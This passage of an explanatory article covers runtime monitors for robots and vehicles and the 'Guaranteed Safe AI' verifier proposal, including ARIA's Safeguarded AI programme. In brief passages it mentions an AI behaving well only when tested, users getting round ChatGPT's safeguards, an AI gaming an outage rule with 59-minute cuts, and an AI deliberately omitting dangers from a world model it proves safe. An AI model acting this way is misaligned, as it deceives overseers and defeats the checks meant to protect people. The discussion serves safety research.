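People noticed the patterns in the Waymo incidents, but a machine can detect some mismatches itself by comparing its safety model's predictions with its sensor measurements. Suppose the delivery robot's model assumes braking of at least 2 m/s². Full braking for a tenth of a second should then cut its speed by at least 0.2 m/s. If the measured speed falls by only 0.1 m/s, the robot has braked less than the model allows.

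### Turning a proof into a check

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, show how to derive such checks from a safety proof. The proof covers every step that the model allows, so it also covers any real step that the model could have produced. Their software uses a theorem prover to reduce the model to arithmetic on two successive measurements. For the robot braking towards a box, the result would look like this:

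v_new ≤ v_old − 2t, p_new ≥ p_old − v_old·t + t², t ≤ 0.1 s.

The speed v must fall fast enough, the gap p must not shrink by more than the braking allows, and at most 0.1 s may pass between measurements. The condition on the gap also fails if the box moves towards the robot. If any condition fails, the proof no longer applies and the system starts its fallback.

Checking only whether the robot is still in the safe set can reveal a problem too late, because the proof does not cover states outside the set. Mitsch and Platzer therefore derive three monitors.

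| Monitor | What it checks | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Whether the proof allows the proposed command | Refuses to accelerate when the gap is too short |
| Model monitor | Whether the model could have produced the last step | Detects that the speed fell by 0.1 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s |
| Prediction monitor | Whether a deviation of a stated size could take the system out of the safe set before the next check | Brakes slightly earlier to leave room for weaker braking |

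The controller monitor does much the same job as an ordinary Simplex monitor, while the other two monitors also deal with errors in the model. In a simulation of a water tank with a maximum level of 1, the controller chose a new inflow every two seconds. At 4 seconds it chose one that could have overfilled the tank, and the controller monitor rejected it. Between 12 and 14 seconds, a disturbance missing from the model raised the level by an extra 0.05 per second. The controller monitor could not detect this, because there was nothing wrong with the command. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the fallback kept the tank from overflowing.

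That worked because the disturbance was small. At 0.5 per second, the extra water could have filled an empty tank between two checks. A prediction monitor can allow for such a disturbance only if the designers have stated how large it can be. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no monitor can guarantee safety if the real system may deviate from its model without limit.

They derived monitors for the tank, adaptive cruise control, a speed-limit system, the European Train Control System and a ground robot. The robot's controller monitor took about 23 seconds to derive and contains only 108 arithmetic and logical operations. Monitors for the whole model were harder to derive. The one for the speed-limit system, made with an older prover, had 19,850 operations, and they derived a prediction monitor only for the tank. These case studies are good evidence that software can derive correct checks,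 but the monitors ran only in the tank simulation.

In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues later extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and evaluated the result on commodity robot hardware. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the technique to a neural network that controls a car on a highway.

### How often does driving software stay inside its model?

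In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) built such a check by hand for Autoware, an open-source driving system. The verified model describes a car steering towards a point on its planned path. Ishii ran 163 driving tasks in two simulators on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, and split the recordings into segments, each leading to one target point. The car had to pass within 0.2 m of the point, with its speed within 0.8 m/s of the planned value.

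| Result for each stretch | Simple simulator | Physics-based simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Inside the model, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| Outside the model, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Outside the model, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The second row supports the proof, because the car never missed a target while it stayed inside the model. The next two rows show that most alarms were justified. In the simple simulator, the car left the model in 6.8% of cases, and in most of those (5.7% of all cases) it also missed its target. With a tolerance of 5 cm, the share in the first row fell to 64% and 44%, which would have made the check much less useful.

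Ishii ran the check on recordings after each drive, with no fallback attached, so the experiment does not show whether an intervention would have helped. The experiment also left out 7 tasks in one simulator and 19 in the other, which produced no recordings because planning or control had failed.

### Enlarging the model until it covers the data

A monitor that required sensor readings to match the model's predictions exactly would raise alarms even on healthy machines. If each of the delivery robot's speed readings can be wrong by 0.05 m/s, a real drop of 0.2 m/s can appear as 0.1 m/s, so the monitor has to tolerate a mismatch of 0.1 m/s. It is then guaranteed to detect a wet floor that halves the braking only after 0.2 s, when the robot has moved almost 0.4 m.

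Conformance testing sets such tolerances from recordings. Engineers add error terms to an ordinary model, and a computer finds the smallest error bounds with which the model's reachable sets contain every recorded run. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a test bench for car brakes, using eight braking runs recorded under different conditions, including wet and corroded discs. Bounds fitted to six of the runs also covered the other two.

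They then doubled one setting in the software that controls the brake pressure. The pressure now rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 s it went outside the old bounds. To cover the new run, the computer had to raise the allowance for errors in braking torque from 0.27 to 0.73. The software change had made a well-tested model wrong, even though the brake disc and pad were the same.

Covering past runs does not guarantee covering the next one. With k error bounds fitted to n runs, the expected share of new runs inside the model is at least

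1 − k/(n + 1),

provided that the new runs come from the same conditions. Six bounds and six runs guarantee only 14%. A guarantee of 95% would take 119 runs. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that they would need many more tests for a useful guarantee, and that after a design change there is none until new measurements arrive. Until then, engineers can only widen the bounds by judgement.

The guarantee becomes useful with more data. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) fitted each model to 200 short recordings of an industrial robot arm. The models covered about 98% of new recordings, compared with a guaranteed average of 97%. But the new recordings came from the same set of experiments, and the guarantee does not hold if operating conditions change.

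### What does 95% confidence promise?

Conformal prediction sets an error bound that allows a stated share of misses instead of trying to cover every case. Suppose the robot has made 99 stops and recorded how far each one overshot the predicted stopping distance. The probability that the next error will be no larger than the 95th smallest of these 99 is at least 95%.

This works because the next error, when added to the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, and in 95 of those places it is no larger than the chosen bound. For n past errors and an accepted miss rate α, the bound is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Kim and colleagues use this rule to set the threshold at which a robot's fallback takes over because the next movements would probably spill a bottle.

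The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how the errors are distributed, but it requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. If someone starts mopping the floor after the 99th stop, for example, the next error is more likely to be the largest of all. High confidence also takes a lot of data, since a bound that holds 99.99% of the time needs at least 9,999 past errors.

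Even when the promise holds, it holds only on average across all situations. Suppose 4% of the robot's stops are on wet floors, and the error exceeds the bound in all of them. On dry floors, it exceeds the bound about 1% of the time. The overall miss rate is then about 5%, as promised, even though the bound always fails on wet floors, where the robot needs it most.

Engineers could calibrate separately for wet floors, but they would need at least 19 wet stops for a 95% bound and a way to tell that the floor is wet. Such data are harder to collect when the cases are dangerous. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) uses simulated cars partly because real-world data rarely contain many safety violations.

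### Bounds that adapt

Adaptive versions adjust the bound as new errors arrive. In a simple version, the robot adds 19 mm to its margin after every miss and removes 1 mm after every stop within the margin. The margin stays level only if one stop in 20 is a miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 5% even if the floor changes. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses this kind of adjustment to decide when a learned safety filter should take over.

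This removes the need for exchangeable cases, but the guarantee still holds only on average, now over time. The robot widens its margin only after a miss, and the first miss may be a collision. A long run of easy stops also shrinks the margin, leaving it smaller when a hard stop follows.

Wide bounds on prediction error can also leave a robot in a crowd with no path that avoids everyone. *CoCoNav* (2026) handles this by checking a normal plan and a backup plan against the current bounds, and braking if neither passes.

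### Coverage and interventions in recent experiments

Calibrated bounds can be much tighter than worst-case ones. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) predicts where a person's body will be and compares the predicted regions with those from a standard that assumes a constant walking speed. The typical calibrated region had less than one seventh of the volume, so a robot arm could keep working closer to people. On recorded human movements, the person was outside the predicted region 1.6 times in 10,000, a low rate that may not hold for people who move differently from those in the recordings.

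A safety filter that switches to its fallback more often is not always safer, because a learned fallback can itself do harm. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), the main controller alone broke the safety limits in 46% of 50 trials. One learned filter cut this to 2%, but another, which switched to its fallback too often, cut it only to 22%.

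Infrequent intervention can be just as misleading. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) gave a simulated robot's safety filter slightly wrong measurements. The hazard rate was 26.9% without the filter and 9.4% when the filter had a 20 mm error in the position of the battery terminals. With a 10 mm error in the geometry of the object the robot was carrying, the rate was higher, at 12.0%, but the filter intervened less often. An operator who watched only the number of interventions would have thought the robot was safer with the second error.

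### When the model predicts probabilities

No single observation can refute a model that gives only probabilities. If the model gives the car ahead a 1% chance of changing lanes in the next few seconds, one lane change doesn't show that the model is wrong. Ten lane changes in 100 independent observations would be very strong evidence against it, because if the model were correct, that many would occur less than once in ten million such samples.

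*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks a model's predictions while the system runs. Before each step, the monitor records the model's probabilities for what may come next, then scores them against what happens. Lower scores mean better predictions. It reports the average score as a range that, with a chosen probability, contains the true value at every moment of the run. On standard test problems, the monitor could often identify the better of two models after a few hundred observations.

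A few hundred observations of ordinary operation may include no dangerous situations, so a model can score well while being wrong about emergencies. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also describe a version of the monitor that gives more weight to steps that matter for safety, such as leaving a state that is inescapable according to the model. The monitor still has to observe some of these steps before it can assess the model.

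### Checking the conditions instead of the predictions

A system can also monitor whether it is still in its operational design domain, which can reveal a problem before any prediction fails. A delivery robot approved only for dry floors could stop as soon as its camera detects a puddle, without first having to brake on it.

Engineers have to turn a phrase such as "light rain" into limits that sensors can check. They also have to cover combinations, because a car may cope with rain and with darkness but not with both. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a framework for aircraft at the German Aerospace Center. Engineers write the aircraft's operating domain as a formal model, and software uses it to generate test scenarios inside the domain and at its edges, for a simulator that can vary rain, snow, fog and daylight. The same model supplies the conditions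 that a monitor checks in flight. The work is ongoing and has no published results, so it does not yet show how reliably such a monitor detects that an aircraft has left its domain.

Domain monitoring covers only the conditions that someone listed and sensors can measure. If nobody listed floor polish, the robot will treat a freshly polished corridor as part of its domain, and only a check on its braking could reveal that its model no longer fits.

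### Models that learn during operation

Once a system has found a mismatch, it can change the model instead of stopping. A digital twin, for example, is a software copy of a particular machine that engineers keep up to date with the machine's data. It could record that one truck's brake pads are wearing faster than those of other trucks because that truck drives mostly in city traffic.

Müller, Löcklin and colleagues, in *Adaptive Models for Safe Maintenance Planning of Cyber-physical Systems*, propose a twin that also creates new models. It plans maintenance for a driverless truck, where a breakdown on a railway crossing could endanger others and no driver is there to help. The twin sorts deviations into three kinds:

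- If the deviation is small, it keeps the model and continues to tune its numbers.
- If the deviation is large and lasting, as on a new route, it looks for another stored model that fits. If none does, it creates one and starts with a large safety margin.
- If the deviation is short but strong, as in a traffic jam, it treats it as an event and learns when such events occur and what effect they have.

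In simulation, the truck learned a road network with two junctions, along with events such as a traffic jam on one stretch of road in 60% of evening rush-hour journeys. Its prediction error eventually fell below 1%. But the researchers had programmed the events themselves, and the simulation measured wear only by operating hours, so the result does not show that the twin can predict real wear. Maintenance also suits this approach because the truck can make several wrong predictions before a part wears out, whereas a single wrong prediction may destroy a braking robot.

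### Why an update can undo a proof

Suppose the robot's twin estimates from 1,000 dry stops that the robot brakes at 2.3 m/s², and replaces the old figure of 2 m/s². At 2 m/s, the monitor now triggers braking when the gap is 1.27 m instead of 1.4 m. The stopping-distance proof is still correct, but it needs a minimum braking figure, and the new one describes typical floors. On a floor that gives exactly 2 m/s², the robot used to stop in time but would now hit the box at about 0.7 m/s.

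A more cautious update can also come too late to restore the safety guarantee. Suppose the robot is driving at 2 m/s with a gap of 1.8 m when the twin lowers the braking figure to 1 m/s². The required gap rises to 2.4 m, which puts the robot outside the safe set. The Simplex proof assumes that the system starts inside that set, so it no longer covers the robot, even though the model is now more accurate.

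Designers can reduce both risks by letting the software widen error bounds automatically but requiring new evidence before it narrows them. The update method in the brake study by Lützow and colleagues has a setting for this, which at its highest value forces the new bounds to contain the old ones and at lower values lets them shrink. Either way, engineers have to repeat the safety calculation, because wider bounds may allow a collision that the old ones ruled out.

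### What these checks cannot catch

On the wet floor, the robot's brakes engage 1.0 m from the box, but it needs 2.0 m to stop. Even a monitor that detected the weak braking instantly would not prevent the collision, because the robot is already braking as hard as it can. The fallback relied on the same incorrect braking figure. A short brake test at the start of the corridor would reveal the problem while there was still room to stop, but not if the wet patch began further along.

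The system also cannot tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. A frozen speed sensor can give the same readings as failed brakes, and a twin that updates on those readings will learn a false braking figure. It is more dangerous when a real mismatch goes undetected. On a slippery floor the wheels may lock and slide, and a sensor that counts wheel turns then reports that the robot has stopped, so the speed check passes while the robot is still moving. An independent measurement, such as the laser-measured gap to the box, would show that it is still moving.

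The hardest case is an object that the system never represents. If the software does not detect a pedestrian, it makes no prediction about that person and has nothing to compare with the sensor readings. Meanwhile, the prediction errors for every tracked vehicle may stay within their bounds. Other drivers sometimes provide a clue, for instance when several cars in a row swerve around road that the model treats as empty. But a system whose worst-case model allows any legal swerve would not detect a mismatch even then.

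## Could the method safeguard general-purpose AI?

The delivery robot can cause harm in only a few ways, and its designers know the physics of all of them. A general-purpose AI system is harder to model because it might write software, advise a patient and order chemicals on the same day. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposes safeguarding such systems with explicit models. It is a position paper that sets out a research plan and reports no experiments.

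"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which is built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check whether a proposed action, or the AI's whole policy for choosing actions, meets the specification, and produces a certificate. The certificate can be a proof that the AI never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

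The AI's output takes effect only if the verifier approves it. This resembles the Simplex architecture, with the AI as the main controller. In both, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the main controller works internally.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give such a guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Unlike a car's brakes, a more capable AI might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

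### How strong can each part be?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Weak options | Intermediate options | Strongest options |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | 0: none; 1: a learned simulator that nobody can read | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics; 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
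| Specification (0 to 7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: ordinary language that an AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic in which neural networks define some concepts; 5: parts that AI writes and people audit | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 0: none; 1 and 2: ordinary tests; 3 to 5: randomised tests and automated searches for failures | 6 and 7: searches that would cover every case if they ran forever | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has missed; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

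They consider a verifier strong enough only at level 8 or above. The latent world models that robots learn from camera images would be at level 1.

Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. But a hand-built model can still contain a wrong number, as the delivery robot's did.

### A certificate for half an hour of electricity

Suppose an AI plans a town's electricity supply for the next half hour. Two power lines bring in electricity from outside, and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). A local power station supplies the rest, and the AI chooses its output.

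The world model assumes that demand stays between 140 and 160 MW, that the station produces within 2 MW of its setting, and that at most one line fails. The specification requires that no line ever carries more than 100 MW, even if the other one fails. The plan then goes through these steps:

1. The AI proposes to run the station at 60 MW.
2. The verifier calculates the worst case. Demand is 160 MW and the station produces only 58 MW, so the town has to bring in 102 MW. If one line fails, the other is overloaded, so the verifier rejects the plan.
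3. The AI proposes 63 MW. The worst case is now 160 − 61 = 99 MW, and the plan passes. The calculation is the certificate, and the grid operator can recheck it.
4. The station runs at 63 MW while a monitor compares demand and output with the assumed ranges.
5. If demand reaches 158 MW and is still rising, a backup controller starts to discharge a battery reserved for this purpose.

A real grid has far too many states to check with a few subtractions, especially if a neural network controls it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, suggests neural certificates for such cases. To produce one, a computer searches for a mathematical function whose properties guarantee that the grid stays stable, such as one whose value keeps falling until the grid settles. The function is hard to find but much easier to check. The barrier functions in aircraft and robot filters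 can serve as certificates of the same kind.

Now suppose a heatwave cuts each line's real capacity to 95 MW. The certificate's arithmetic is still correct, but if one line fails, the other may have to carry 99 MW. The monitor does not detect the problem because demand and output are within their ranges. Dalrymple and colleagues want systems to watch for signs that the world model is wrong, but to catch this error, someone would have had to include line temperature among the things the monitor checks.

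### People, biology and harm

The town's plan needs only a few measurable quantities. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that most of the real world is different, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data on the starting conditions.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA shows the difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI that verifies that each sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Its world model would have to describe how molecular structures cause disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likens the biological knowledge required for such schemes to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Engineers could more easily prove that a DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list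 of known pathogens. That proof would be useful, but it would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

People are also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that the model should instead allow a set of behaviours, and that the specification should hold for all of them. The Munich traffic monitor does this with every legal movement of other cars. This works on roads because speed and acceleration have limits, but nothing similar limits what a reader might do with an AI's advice. If the model allows readers to do anything, the verifier will reject an explanation of how locks work, along with much else that is useful. Assuming that readers are honest would avoid this, but the guarantee would then not cover readers who use the explanation to commit burglary.

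Writing the specification is also difficult, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers can use a measurable substitute, but a capable AI may satisfy the substitute while defeating its purpose, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose that, under the town's specification, no household may lose power for more than an hour at a time. When electricity is short, the AI could cut off the same households for 59 minutes, reconnect them briefly and cut them off again.

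Dalrymple and colleagues reply that AI can help write specifications, for example by searching for cases where two drafts give different answers. A second draft that limited the total time without power would expose the 59-minute trick, but the search would miss any harm that both drafts leave out.

### Does the model have to be perfect?

Defenders of the approach also reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, and the AI provably meets the specification according to the model, then Dalrymple and colleagues put the probability that it meets the specification for n steps in the real world at

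(1 − ε)ⁿ or more.

For the town, each step is half an hour. If ε is one in 1,000, the guarantee is 95% for a day but only 24% for 30 days. To guarantee 95% for a year, ε must be no higher than about one in 340,000. Confirming such a low rate from observation alone would take about 58 years without a single model error, by the formula used earlier for clean driving records. The true risk may be much lower, since many model errors would do no harm. But calculating the guarantee requires a value for ε, and past errors are a poor guide to ε because a general-purpose AI keeps meeting new kinds of situation.

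Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI's own model may consist of billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, so its existence does not solve the problem. Their stronger point is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes these explicit. A regulator can then challenge an assumption such as a line capacity of 100 MW, which would not be possible if it were hidden in a neural network.

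Restricting the AI to one domain avoids many of these difficulties, but the system is then no longer general-purpose. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified tools but argues that restricting AI to them would be uncompetitive. A company that accepted the restriction could lose customers to one that did not. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes to solve this with a legal ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, similar to the ban on selling drugs without them. Such a ban would protect careful companies from less careful rivals only where governments enforced it.

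### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has backed this research with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. According to Ammann, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

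In April 2025, nine teams were starting work on guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's intended applications included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

ARIA then stopped an £18 million competition to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper, and moved the money to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway.

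It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In her plan of May 2026, she concludes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and aims to make society more resilient instead. The programme still develops the mathematics, but it no longer depends on powerful AI having to pass through a verifier, which is a substantial retreat from its original purpose. The change supports the objection about competition, since ARIA could not assume that developers would accept the restriction.

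The results so far are mostly research and tools in progress. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, at least seven of which had closed by September 2026. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA is also funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. ARIA has not reported an AI system that runs real infrastructure under a certificate like the one in the grid example.

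The cybersecurity projects include work on containing AI agents, and this may be the most direct way to apply the method to general-purpose AI. Proving that an agent's software cannot open an unauthorised network connection requires a model of a computer, which is far easier to build than a model of society. The proof would hold whatever task the agent was doing. But it would limit only where the agent can send information, so an agent with permission to write reports could still write a misleading one.

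### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, the labor that proofs required was a strong objection to the whole plan. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of a secure operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. It also cites a 2025 benchmark in which general-purpose AI models wrote verified code for between 27% and 82% of tasks, depending on the proof language.

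Mathematics provided a much larger demonstration in October 2026. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to translate it into about 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In September, Anthropic had published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had also expected to take years (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*).

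These results support Dalrymple and colleagues' prediction that AI could take over much of the proving. The main benefit for safeguarding would be speed. If AI can also prove properties of control software quickly, engineers could get a new certificate whenever they retrain a controller or correct its model.

But making proofs easier to produce improves only the verifier. Axiom's project exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, including one in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Lean can expose such problems because the definition of a group specifies it completely, so nothing has to be measured. A power line's capacity does have to be measured and can be lower in a heatwave than in winter, but Lean will accept a valid proof that assumes 100 MW in either case.

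Lean checks Axiom's proof, so nobody needs to read all of it, but a person still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem. That is manageable for the classification, whose conclusion is a list of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups. For a general-purpose AI, the corresponding statement would include the world model and the definition of harm, and could be too long for anyone to check properly.

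AI could also help to write and review that statement. But if an AI leaves a danger out of the model, by mistake or on purpose, it can then produce a valid proof that its plan is safe. One of the programme's open questions, according to Ammann, is how far people can rely on AI for this work.

Computers are much easier to model than people, but even they do not always match their models. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which a proof about a program may not cover.
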